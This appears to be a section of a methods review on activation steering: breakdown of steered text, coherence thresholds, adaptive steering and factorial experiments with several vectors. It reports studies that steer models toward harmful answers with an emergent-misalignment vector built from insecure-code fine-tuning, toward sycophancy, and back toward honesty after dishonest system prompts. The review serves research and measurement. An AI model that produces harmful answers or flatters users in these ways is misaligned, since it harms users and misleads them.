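Bodin and colleagues counted only repetition and loops as degenerate, but steered text can also fail in ways that no repetition test detects. The breakdown region is the range of strengths at which output fails a stated quality threshold, so its limits depend on which failures the experimenter measures and how many the threshold allows.

### Kinds of failure

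| Failure | What the output looks like | Measure that catches it | Measure that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same words or phrases over and over | Share of repeated word sequences | Perplexity |
| Gibberish | Random words or sudden changes of language | Perplexity under the unsteered model | Repetition rate |
| Loss of topic | Fluent text that drifts away from the question | Judge that sees the question and the whole answer | Perplexity, repetition rate |
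| Ignoring the prompt | Much the same text for every question | Matching answers to their prompts | Judge of fluency alone |
| Loss of capability | Fluent, relevant and wrong | Tasks with known answers | Coherence score |

Perplexity is the least reliable of these measures when used alone, because a low value can come from either coherent or repetitive text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite kinds of collapse. Llama-3.2 reached a perplexity of 1,870 under strong steering, and Qwen2.5, which switched to Chinese, exceeded 2,400. Gemma-3 models repeated words such as "contentment", and their perplexity stayed low because a repeated word is easy to predict. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity fell slightly while the text remained coherent.

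Trait scores can also miss repetition. A model that repeats one Chinese phrase, for example, still counts as a success on a measure of whether it writes in Chinese. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers models from English to Chinese and finds that strong steering in later layers makes output more repetitive even where language control stays high.

Combining several rules helps detect broken output, but some can still be missed. *Look Before You Steer* flags an answer if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. These rules flagged about 24% of outputs at layer 20. An answer that alternates between two words could pass all three, because neither word follows itself and the pattern is easy to predict. Counting repeated sequences of several words would catch such answers.

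A judge model can detect loss of topic if it is given the question. At very large strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. To test for this, the experimenter can show a judge one answer with five of the test prompts and ask which prompt it answers. If the judge is right only 20% of the time, as expected by chance, the prompt no longer affects the output. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) uses a judge in two stages on about 144,000 passages, first to decide whether a passage is degenerate and then to classify the kind of degeneracy.

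The judge's instructions can also make the coherence score depend on the trait being steered. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses a coherence scale from 0 to 100 on which a perfect answer "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". Hallucination is one of the paper's target traits, so successful steering could lower the coherence score of readable text. Text that was not valid English also scored 0 under the original wording, which Heyman and Vandeputte had to change to test answers in other languages.

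Loss of capability is the hardest failure to see because the text looks normal, and a coherence score can't replace a capability test. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that accuracy rises from 30–35% among the least coherent responses to 70–90% among the most coherent, and concludes that loss of coherence directly predicts loss of reasoning. This holds for averages, but the correlation across individual responses is only about 0.30 in both models tested, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

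### Estimating the limit

Studies use such different coherence thresholds that their breakdown points are rarely comparable. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* keeps settings with a mean coherence above 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) requires at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence. A mean can also hide failures, since a mean of 80 out of 100 could come from uniformly decent answers or from a mixture in which one answer in five is gibberish. The share of answers that pass a fixed standard is easier to interpret.

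Suppose an answer passes if it scores above 50 out of 100, and the experimenter decides before the sweep that 90% of answers must pass. An invented vector gives pass rates of 98%, 98%, 95%, 75% and 23% at α = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the limit lies between 4 and 6. A falling logistic fits these rates:

C(α) = C₀ / (1 + e^(k(α − m)))

Here C₀ is approximately the unsteered pass rate, m is the strength at which half of it has gone, and k is the steepness. The curve crosses a threshold T at

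α_T = m + ln(C₀/T − 1) / k

With C₀ = 0.98, m = 7 and k = 1.2, the limit is 5.0 for a threshold of 90%, 5.8 for 80% and 7.0 for 50%.

The next step is to add doses near the crossing, for example at 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and refit. With 200 prompts, a single dose at the 90% crossing would locate it to about ±0.5, if the slope there were already known. The 50% crossing can be located more precisely, to about ±0.25, because the curve is steeper there, but at that strength half of the answers have failed. The bootstrap over whole prompts, described earlier for midpoints, also gives a confidence interval for the crossing. The lower end of that interval is the appropriate choice for a safe maximum. If the pass rate never falls below the threshold, the limit is right-censored at the highest tested dose. Negative strengths need their own curve and limit.

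Some researchers derive the threshold from the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) tests 15 logarithmically spaced strengths on five tasks and measures coherence as the mean log-probability of the tokens. It sets the threshold by applying Otsu's method, which finds the value that best divides a set of numbers into two groups, to the coherence of unsteered outputs. It then uses the largest strength at which coherence stays above that threshold. Most unsteered outputs are normal, so a threshold that divides them into two groups may reject ordinary text. Repetitive text also scores high on mean log-probability, for the same reason that it has low perplexity, and five tasks are too few to locate precisely the strength at which coherence falls below the threshold.

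### Searching for a target coherence

To compare steering methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte estimate the trait score at a fixed level of coherence. They use binary search to find the steering strength α that gives this coherence, starting with the range 0 to 10 and testing the midpoint, 5. If mean coherence there is above the target, the lower bound moves up to 5; otherwise, the upper bound moves down to 5. The search repeats this on the remaining interval until the interval is narrower than 0.01 or a set number of steps is reached. They then interpolate the trait score between the two tested coherence levels immediately above and below the target.

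If the true crossing were at 3.3, the search would test 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125, narrowing the crossing to between 3.125 and 3.75. This is efficient, but it assumes that coherence falls steadily with strength. Noise can also send the search into the wrong half, usually when the midpoint is close to the target, and the search has no step for going back. Twenty questions with 10 answers each are too few to justify a final interval of 0.01. For a full curve, the experimenter can add the search's doses to those of the main sweep and fit them together.

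Their results also show that methods with similar scores at one coherence threshold can differ widely at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, two versions of their method scored 96.8 and 98.8 for the target traits at a coherence of 80, but 45.0 and 74.7 at the stricter coherence level that prompting achieves. This is a good reason to report scores for at least two thresholds.

### Scoring coherent answers changes the sample

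Researchers often drop incoherent answers before scoring the trait, so the remaining answers come from a different set of prompts at each dose. For example, 100 prompts might include 50 that produce the trait 80% of the time and 50 that produce it 20% of the time. The overall rate is 50% while every answer is coherent. If a higher dose makes 40 answers from the first group incoherent but leaves each prompt's tendency unchanged, 18 of the remaining 60 answers show the trait. The rate falls to 30%, although steering has not weakened the trait for any prompt. If the 40 incoherent answers had come from the second group instead, the rate would have risen to 70%.

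*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) gives a reason to expect the first pattern. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a text over several steps instead of writing it word by word, and shows that each example has its own minimum strength for reaching the target. A strength high enough for a resistant example overshoots for examples that already lean towards the target, and these lose coherence first.

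Scoring all answers avoids this selection but mixes two effects. A judge will usually find no trait in gibberish, so a falling score could mean that the trait is weaker or that more answers are incoherent. The solution is to report the share of answers that are coherent, the trait rate among those answers, and the product of the two. This product is the joint rate, the share of all answers that are coherent and show the trait.

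Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, provide the data for such a table. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and added this vector to the original model at layers 0 to 15. They tested the steered model on 313 harmful requests and counted an answer as coherent if it scored above 50 out of 100.

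| Strength α | Coherent | Harmful among coherent | Coherent and harmful | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 (100%) | 1 of 313 (0.3%) | 0.3% | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 (20%) | 40 of 63 (63%) | 12.8% | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 (1.3%) | 0 of 4 | 0% | 4.30 |

The joint rate peaked at 37.4% at α = 2.5. By α = 3, so few answers were coherent that the joint rate could not have exceeded 20%. The drop does not show that the model was becoming safer, because most of its coherent answers at that strength were harmful. At α = 5, the rate among coherent answers is almost uninformative because there were only four. Even if the true rate were 50%, all four would be harmless about 6% of the time.

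A joint rate of zero can also come from a model whose output has not broken down. Cao and colleagues built a control vector from fine-tuning on secure code and added it at a strength of 3, at layers 22 to 25. The steered model gave no harmful answers to the same requests, and all 313 answers were coherent.

Comparing two doses using only the prompts that give coherent answers at both keeps the sample constant. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues do this for the paired tests in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026). The result then applies only to prompts that withstand steering, and there are fewer of these at each higher dose. Sharma and colleagues also exclude any result from their claims if more than 20% of the answers are degenerate, a rule they fixed before grading, but they warn that the remaining answers can be a biased sample even below that level. For example, if 20% of answers are degenerate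 and half of the rest show the trait, the rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 60% had every answer been readable.

### Limits in four models

Sharma and colleagues steered four models towards and away from sycophancy, using a unit-length vector at layer 20 and the two layers next to it. They tested ten strengths from −6 to 30, with five methods of handling remembered information about the user. They called a result healthy if at most 20% of answers were degenerate, and counted a model as crashed at a given strength if at least 80% were degenerate under each of the five memory methods.

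| Model | Healthy | Unhealthy in some or all conditions | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6 (all five), 6 (three of five) | 20 or more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | | |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | | |

The tested doses give only a range for each limit. Mistral's upper limit lies somewhere between 2.5 and 6, and Llama's point of complete collapse between 6 and 20. Because α is the absolute length of the added vector here, some of the differences between the models may only reflect the size of their activations.

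Output that counts as "healthy" can still be impaired. At strengths of 20 or more, 87–92% of Phi's answers reached the 512-token maximum, so the judges read truncated text, even though fewer than 2% of its answers were degenerate at 20. Qwen's average accuracy without any memory defence fell from 37.8% at α = 1.5 to 24.7% at α = 30, according to one of the three judges. Qwen never passed the 20% limit for degenerate answers, so that limit alone would not have revealed the loss. Its overall sycophancy rate stayed near 80%, but that figure depends heavily on one task where the rate was already close to 100%. On questions of objective fact, a strength of 28 made Qwen significantly more sycophantic according to two of the three judges, which may explain part of the loss of accuracy.

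The limits also depend on the layer. In a later check on 60 questions, a strength of 28 produced degenerate answers from Qwen to every question at layer 16, 58% at layer 18 and none at layer 20. In all four models, output broke down more easily with steering at earlier layers. *Steering the Language Axis* found roughly the reverse, so depth alone is a poor guide to where steering is safe.

### In-Distribution Steering

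If each prompt and token tolerates a different steering strength, a single strength α will be too weak for some and too strong for others. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets α separately for each token, using the largest value that keeps the steered activation within the normal range for text that shows the target behaviour.

They first collect activations at the last token of prompts where the model does or doesn't show the behaviour. They reduce these to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and keep 40% of the variance. In this smaller space, they measure how far an activation x is from the target group with the Mahalanobis distance,

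d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the group's mean and Σ its covariance matrix. This counts distance relative to the group's spread, so a step in a direction where activations vary a lot adds less than an equal step where they vary little. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of the group's own distances.

Adding αv moves the activation along a straight line, so d² is quadratic in α. Setting d² = ε² gives aα² + bα + c = 0, and the method uses the larger solution. If there is no real solution, the line never enters the normal region, and the method uses α = −b/(2a), where d² is smallest.

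In an invented two-dimensional example, the target group has mean (5, 1), standard deviations of 1 and 2, and no correlation. The steering vector is (1, 0), and ε² = 6.

| Token's activation | Chosen α | Final d² |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7.4 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 3.4 | 6 |
| (0, 7) | 5.0 | 9 |

The second token was already well inside the group's region, but the method still pushed it to the far edge. The third token ended up outside the region because the fallback steered it even though no strength would have brought it inside. The formula therefore guarantees slightly less than the method's name suggests.

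Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with contrastive activation addition at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with an adaptive method called MERA, on six models and three open-ended tasks. In-Distribution Steering had the best average rank of the four methods for number of answers corrected, at 1.39. Its average rank for perplexity was 2.72, compared with 2.06 for the fixed strength of 1. On the refusal task, the fixed strength of 1 corrected more answers than In-Distribution Steering in three of the six models and had lower perplexity in all six.

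The fixed method may have been weaker on the other tasks only because its strength was too low. In Gemma-2-2B, In-Distribution Steering used an average strength of 0.12 to 0.33 across layers and tokens, while the fixed method, set to a strength of 1, averaged 0.08. A full sweep of fixed strengths would show how much of the advantage comes from adapting the strength and how much from steering more strongly. The researchers measured text quality only by perplexity, so they could have missed repetition.

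### Steering only some tokens

Steering only some tokens can also limit damage. Herbster and colleagues train a classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest activations. For each token they calculate the projection ρ, its position along the steering direction, and steer only if ρ is below the classifier's boundary m. One version moves the token to a fixed target beyond the boundary. The other, with α = 1, reflects it across the boundary by adding 2(m − ρ). In this invented example, m = 2, the target is 5, and ordinary steering adds 4 to every token.

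| Position before | Ordinary steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

They tested these methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. All the methods restored much of the honesty or compassion. Ordinary steering reduced scores on all three capability benchmarks, even though the researchers had chosen its settings to preserve coherence. Reflection preserved the scores best. The fixed-target version reduced Llama's capability during honesty steering, where activations from neutral text fell near or below the boundary and received an unnecessary correction.

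The methods differed more in longer conversations. Ordinary steering produced the most repetition, within and between turns, and coherence under compassion steering declined over ten turns. A steering-strength limit estimated from single answers may therefore be too high for a chatbot.

Heyman and Vandeputte instead train a small function to imitate the effect of a written instruction by predicting how strongly to steer each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, with steering at one layer and coherence matched to that of prompting, this raised the average trait score from 50.1 with a constant strength to 74.7. With steering at every layer, the score rose only from 91.3 to 96.4, and in Llama-3.2-3B the constant strength did slightly better. Varying the strength by token seems to matter most when the intervention is otherwise crude.

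These comparisons are hard to interpret if one method also applies a larger total push. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the direction, layer, strength per token and total budget the same and changing only which tokens are steered. Comparisons should also control for added corrections. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), for example, steers a random subset of tokens but also restores each activation's original length, limits its projection on the steering vector and penalises repeated words. Any of these corrections could move the breakdown point. For any method that steers only some tokens, a dose-response plot should give the share of tokens steered and the average push, because α alone no longer describes the dose.

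### How well distance predicts failure

In-Distribution Steering relies on the idea that activations far from normal produce bad text. Xu and colleagues assume the same in their formula for validity decay. The evidence that distance predicts failure is mixed.

Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse on the refusal task to larger average strengths. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was almost the same on all three tasks (0.27, 0.28 and 0.28), while perplexity was 6.11, 3.92 and 18.10. The tasks used different vectors, so the same strength may not steer the model equally hard on each, but the averages alone don't explain why only one task collapsed. The researchers set the distance limit at the 95th percentile by analogy with the usual 5% significance level. When they varied the limit, steering worked slightly better with looser limits. They don't report how text quality changed,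 so their results don't show that text starts to fail at the 95th percentile.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two interventions that displaced activations by nearly the same amount. Suppressing one feature at a coefficient of −1000 gave activations 1.57 times their normal length, with a cosine of 0.64 to the originals, and produced stock phrases about strategy. Suppressing several features together at −500 gave activations 1.50 times their normal length, with the same cosine, and produced placeholder text. Length and angle therefore can't predict which kind of failure will occur. The paper's own conclusion, that loss of coherence depends on the direction of the push and not its size, is too strong, because both outputs were already damaged and the flagged failures came mainly from two prompts with rigid formats.

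Mahalanobis distance might predict failure better because it takes direction into account, but a version that keeps 40% of the variance can't detect damage in the remaining 60%. An experimenter can check whether distance helps by recording each answer's largest distance during a sweep, fitting one model that predicts failure from α alone and another that uses both α and distance, and comparing their predictions on new prompts. If including distance doesn't improve the predictions, the measured coherence curve is the better basis for a limit.

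## Factorial experiments with two or more vectors

Separate dose-response curves for each vector, however precise, don't show what the vectors do together. Suppose that 5% of outputs show a behaviour without steering, and 20% show it with either vector A or vector B alone. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) An experimenter who varies one vector at a time measures only these three rates, and the rate with both vectors could still be 10%, 35% or 80%.

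Fixing A at its best strength and then varying B has the same weakness. It shows B's effect only when A is present, but an interaction is the difference between B's effect with A and its effect without A. Measuring it requires all four combinations (neither vector, A alone, B alone, and both). An experiment that includes them is called a factorial experiment, a design that the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed in agricultural research. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) quotes Fisher's view that single-factor experiments throw "no light whatever" on interactions.

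Fisher also argued that factorial experiments are more efficient. With 800 answers, a one-at-a-time experiment has three groups of about 267 and estimates the effect of A by comparing two of them. A factorial experiment has four groups of 200 and compares all 400 answers that have A with all 400 that don't. The one-at-a-time experiment would need 1,200 answers to match that precision. ISIS-2, a trial with 17,187 patients, used this advantage to test streptokinase and aspirin together after suspected heart attacks. Its investigators assumed that the drugs did not interact. That assumption is risky for steering vectors because they all act on the same residual stream.

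### The 2×2 design

The smallest factorial experiment has two factors with two levels each. Here each factor is a steering vector, set to either zero strength or a fixed dose. Suppose 45% of outputs show the behaviour when both vectors are at their fixed doses.

| | B off | B on | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 5% | 20% | +15 points |
| A on | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Effect of A | +15 points | +25 points | |

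The main effect of A is the average of its two effects, 20 points. This is larger than the effect of A alone, so the two shouldn't be confused when the vectors interact. The interaction contrast is the difference between A's two effects:

I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.10

Here p₁₁ is the rate with both vectors, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with only one, and p₀₀ is the unsteered rate. Yates halved this contrast, to 0.05 in this example, so that main effects and interactions would have the same standard error. In a regression with each vector coded as −1 for off and +1 for on, the interaction coefficient is half of that, 0.025. Researchers therefore need to state which version they report.

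With 200 independent prompts in each cell, the standard error of I is

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 200) ≈ 0.055

The surplus of 0.10 is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21. The main effect is much clearer, at 0.20 with a standard error of 0.028. Detecting the interaction with 80% power would take about 480 prompts per cell. Interactions tend to be smaller than main effects, so experiments large enough to detect main effects often have too few prompts to detect interactions.

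### Choosing the scale in advance

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on three scales, which make very different predictions for the same single-vector results.

| Scale on which effects add up | Prediction for both vectors | Meaning of an observed 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | Synergy |
| Log-odds | 54% | Antagonism |
| Logarithm of probability | 80% | Antagonism |

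On the probability scale, each vector adds 15 points to the baseline of 5%, so the additive prediction for both together is 35%. In log-odds, each adds 1.56 to a baseline of −2.94, which predicts 0.17, or 54%. On the multiplicative scale, each vector multiplies the rate by four, which predicts a 16-fold increase, to 80%. The observed rate is about 45%. Its log-odds are 0.37 below the additive prediction, with a standard error of 0.43. The experiment provides no clear evidence of synergy on the probability scale or of antagonism on the log-odds scale. Detecting a log-odds interaction of this size with 80% probability would take about 2,100 prompts per cell.

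What counts as an interaction depends on the scale, so an experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the data can often report whichever result they prefer. The choice should depend on the purpose of the experiment.

Log-odds are the better default for questions about mechanism. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering with two vectors multiplies each token's probability by a factor of exp(α₁M₁(z) + α₂M₂(z)), so the vectors' effects on the log-odds between any two tokens add exactly. For a behaviour that many different tokens can express, the effects add only approximately, even in this model, and real networks also have nonlinear layers after the steered one. A departure from additivity in log-odds therefore doesn't prove that two concepts interact inside the network, but it is more informative than a departure from additivity in percentage points.

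Probabilities are usually better for questions about consequences. If a developer wants to know how many extra harmful answers two vectors will produce together, percentage points give that count directly. Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute for decades. *Distributional interaction* describes the choice of scale as controversial and cites arguments for the additive scale when the aim is to detect synergy between causes of disease. It also warns that interactions measured with odds ratios depend partly on the baseline risk. The same pair of vectors could therefore appear to interact differently on two sets of prompts.

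Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If A raises a behaviour from 5% to 20% when B is off but lowers it from 40% to 25% when B is on, no change of scale that preserves the order of the rates can make the effects additive. Reversals like this are the most convincing kind of interaction. For other interactions, the experimenter should specify one scale before the experiment and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the interaction on other scales.

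### More of the same vector

The effects of two vectors may also fail to add up because the vectors do the same thing. Suppose vectors A and B are both copies of the vector in the earlier worked example, whose curve rose from 5% to 85% with a midpoint of 4. Adding both at a strength of 2 is then the same as adding one at a strength of 4.

| Strength of each copy | One copy | Additive probabilities predict | Additive log-odds predict | Both copies |
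|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 85% | 93% | 76% |

The copies seem to show synergy at the low dose and antagonism at the high dose, on both scales, although a vector can't interact with itself in any interesting sense. Both results occur because the doses add but the curve is steepest in the middle, so the effects don't add.

Pharmacologists test for additive doses by finding combinations that should all produce the same outcome. If A alone reaches 45% at a strength of 4 and B alone reaches it at 6, then additive doses imply 45% at every combination for which

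α_A / 4 + α_B / 6 = 1

The natural first test is to combine half of each dose, a strength of 2 for A and 3 for B. A rate well above 45% means that the vectors have more effect together than they would if one merely substituted for the other. This test requires a dose-response curve for each vector, which a 2×2 experiment alone can't provide. The two definitions agree when log-odds rise in a straight line with each strength, which is another reason to start with doses in the range where that holds.

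The doses of two nearly parallel vectors will be almost additive, because the sum of the vectors is close to a longer version of either one. But vectors at right angles could also act as substitutes if later layers respond to both in the same way, so the cosine between two vectors can't replace the experiment.

### False interactions from ceilings and breakdown

A ceiling on how often a behaviour can occur makes vectors look antagonistic. If each vector alone raises the rate from 50% to 80%, adding the two increases predicts an impossible 110% for the pair. Adding the increases in log-odds instead predicts 94%, which is possible, but the problem remains if the true ceiling is below 100%. Suppose that 10% of the prompts never produce the behaviour, and the other 90% follow the additive log-odds model exactly. The overall rates are then 45% without steering, 72% with either vector and 85% with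 both. Applying the additive log-odds model to the overall rates predicts 89% for the pair, which is too high because the unresponsive prompts limit the rate to 90%.

Breakdown can also make two vectors look antagonistic. In the original 2×2 example, suppose that with both vectors 54% of coherent answers show the behaviour, as additive log-odds predict, but only 83% of answers are coherent. If a judge finds no behaviour in the rest, the recorded rate is 0.54 × 0.83, or 45%, and the apparent antagonism comes entirely from the incoherent answers.

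The combined cell is the most likely to break down because it has the largest total push. If c is the cosine between the vectors and η₁ and η₂ are their relative doses, the combined relative dose is

η = √(η₁² + η₂² + 2η₁η₂c)

Two doses of 0.3 therefore produce a combined push of length 0.42 if the vectors are at right angles, 0.52 if their cosine similarity c is 0.5, and 0.6 if they are parallel. A useful control replaces B with a random vector, scaled so that the combined push is as long as that of A and B together. If coherence falls as much with the random vector, the fall probably has little to do with B's meaning.

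The experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing doses from the single-vector curves. Each dose should have a clear effect on its own but leave room for a larger effect, and a short trial should confirm that the cell combining both vectors passes the coherence threshold. Coherence also needs its own 2×2 analysis.

### Three or more vectors

With k vectors at two levels each, a full factorial has 2^k combinations: 8 for three vectors, 16 for four and 32 for five. The calculations follow one rule. Write − for off and + for on in each vector's column, and multiply columns to get the signs for an interaction. Any effect is then the average outcome in the runs marked + minus the average in the runs marked −. (This rule gives Yates's halved version of the interactions.)

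For three vectors, the main effect of A is the average of four comparisons, one for each combination of B and C. The AB interaction is the average of its values with C off and with C on, and the three-way interaction, ABC, is half the difference between those values. Because every effect is estimated from all the answers, adding a third vector doesn't make the estimate for A less precise, provided that the total stays at 800 answers and the variance is similar across cells.

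A three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for the factors' separate effects and their two-way interactions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three prompt formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. To calculate the three-way interaction, it subtracts the baseline and the effect of each factor measured alone from the observed result, which leaves the two-way interactions in. Suppose the baseline is 10%, vectors A, B and C each add 10 points alone, A and B together add 30, and C adds 10 whatever else is present. All three together give 50%, while the sum of separate effects predicts 40%, so the paper's formula would give a three-way interaction of 10 points. The true three-way interaction is zero, because A and B have the same surplus with or without C. The formula can detect that a combination departs from the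 sum of separate effects, but it can't identify which factors are responsible.

### Centre points and prompts as blocks

Two levels can't show whether a response is curved, since a straight line fits any two points. Curvature can be tested by adding a centre point, a run with every vector halfway between its low and high levels. If the surface has no curvature, the outcome there should equal the average of the corners, which is 22.5% in the 2×2 example. A centre result of 40% from 200 prompts would be about 4.7 standard errors above that average, which is strong evidence that the surface is curved on the probability scale.

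In coded variables, the average response at the corners minus the response at the centre equals b₁₁ + b₂₂, the sum of the coefficients of the two squared terms in a second-degree polynomial. The check therefore can't show which vector causes the curvature, and it can miss curvature if the response bends upwards along one vector and downwards along the other. But it needs only one extra run, and a clear difference is a reason to move on to a design for curved surfaces. Factors without a halfway level, such as a choice between two extraction methods, have no centre point.

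Every cell should use the same prompts, just as every dose in a sweep should. Statisticians call these prompts blocks, because each one is tested under every combination. The paired standard error described earlier still applies, with y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ as the value for each prompt. If a prompt's answers had a correlation of 0.2 between cells, the standard error in the worked example would fall from 0.055 to about 0.050. For log-odds, bootstrapping over whole prompts also accounts for this pairing.

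### Fractional designs

A fractional factorial runs only some of the combinations. The usual half fraction for four vectors uses all eight combinations of A, B and C and sets D = ABC. The table lists these eight runs with invented log-odds for the behaviour.

| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + | −2.3 |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − | −1.5 |
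| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − | −1.5 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + | −0.3 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + | −0.9 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − | −1.3 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − | −1.3 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 1.1 |

The columns for AB and CD are identical. The average is −0.6 in the runs marked + and −1.4 in the runs marked −, which gives an interaction of 0.8. This interaction could be between A and B, between C and D, or partly from each pair, and more prompts per run wouldn't separate the two. Statisticians call effects that share a column aliased. AC is also aliased with BD, and AD with BC. Each main effect is aliased with a three-way interaction, which is usually a smaller risk.

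Two more runs can separate AB from CD in this example. Runs 1 and 4 already have C and D off, so testing A alone and B alone completes a 2×2 experiment on A and B. If the interaction is between C and D, both new runs should give −1.3, and the AB contrast should be −0.3 + 1.3 + 1.3 − 2.3 = 0. If it is between A and B, both should give −2.1 and the contrast should be 1.6, which is twice 0.8 because this contrast isn't halved. This assumes that three-way interactions are negligible. The single-vector sweeps may already include these two runs, if they used the same prompts, doses, decoding settings and judge.

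For four vectors, the full 16 runs are usually better than the half fraction. With 200 prompts, the other eight runs need only 1,600 more answers, which are worth generating because they allow every two-way interaction to be estimated separately. Fractions become more attractive with five vectors, because setting E = ABCD gives 16 runs in which no two-way interaction is aliased with another or with a main effect. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, a trial that used a half fraction to test six changes to the feedback given to clinicians, managers and audit staff. Its 638 participants covered 32 of the 64 combinations, and its two-way interactions were aliased only with higher-order ones.

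Plackett-Burman designs can test 11 factors in 12 runs by assuming that interactions are negligible. In the 12-run version, each estimated main effect includes plus or minus a third of every two-way interaction between the other factors. An interaction of 0.9 between A and B therefore shifts the estimated effect of each of the other nine vectors up or down by 0.3. With 11 vectors, 45 two-way interactions can shift each estimate in this way.

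These designs are unsafe for steering vectors in two common situations: when the vectors are likely to interact, for example because they have similar directions or target related traits, and when the combined push may break the text. In the standard 12-run table, eleven runs switch on five vectors and one switches on all eleven. If each vector has a relative dose of 0.2 and all are at right angles, the combined doses are 0.45 and 0.66, which may break the text in many models. A Plackett-Burman design is more suitable for a first look at many small changes, if the experimenter then retests the largest effects in a full factorial.

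### Designed experiments on prompts and retrieval

Researchers use factorial methods with language models mostly to study prompts and software components. Gao and colleagues used a factorial design to test what a single steering vector's effect depends on. They crossed six assignments of meanings to answers, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, which gave 108 conditions for each vector and pair of answers. Changing only the letters could not have separated a preference for a label from a preference for its position on the page.

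Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 prompt instructions, such as "think step by step" and "draw a table", for their effect on mathematics problems. They allowed exactly three instructions in each prompt, because long lists can confuse a model. That left 455 possible combinations, and each design tested 21 of them. They chose the combinations so that each instruction, and each pair of instructions, appeared about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems in every run.

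A similar limit would suit steering, where the number of active vectors largely determines the total push. But the 21 prompts covered at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of instructions, and the analysis could estimate only main effects. In all three tuned versions of the design, setting up equations and drawing tables reduced accuracy. On new problems, prompts with the three worst-ranked instructions lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points for eight of the nine designs tested. The three best-ranked instructions raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, though the baseline of about 83% left little room for improvement. A randomly chosen design did about as well in this final test, so the practical benefit of the optimised ones remains uncertain.

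In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) ran the DeepSeek prompt experiment as a full factorial with four factors: whether the prompt put the model's role before or after the problem, whether it included formulas, how long it was and how precisely it described the role. They collected eight answers for each of the 16 combinations and gave each proof up to six points, minus one point per 1,000 tokens. They were mainly interested in the first two factors and treated the other two as blocks. Their model includes interactions between the first two factors and the blocks, but not the interaction between role position and formulas, which the 16 combinations would have allowed them to estimate.

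They conclude that role position and formulas have too little effect to matter, using a threshold of 0.5, which they describe as roughly half a point. But they coded the factors as −1 and +1, so each coefficient is half the difference between levels. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means a full point, and the coefficient of 0.283 for formulas means a difference of 0.57 points. All 128 answers were to the same statistics exercise, so the result may not apply to other problems.

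The largest of these experiments studied retrieval systems, which find documents for a language model to use in its answers. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, considered eight components with two to five options each, giving 30,720 combinations. A model with all main effects and two-way interactions has 232 parameters. They used an algorithm to choose 242 combinations by D-optimality, a rule that minimises the joint uncertainty of the estimates. Such designs are useful when factors have different numbers of levels or when some combinations are impossible.

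Based on separate measurements, three improvements to retrieval quality were predicted to give a combined gain of 47%, but the pipeline that included all three gained only 17%. That pipeline also changed other components, such as how it split documents, so the shortfall isn't a reliable measure of how the three interact. The designed experiment gives better evidence, with two interactions that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both involved the embedding model, which turns text into vectors for searching. Levy and colleagues suggest that a second ranking step helps less when the embedding model has already found good documents, which would be a ceiling effect.

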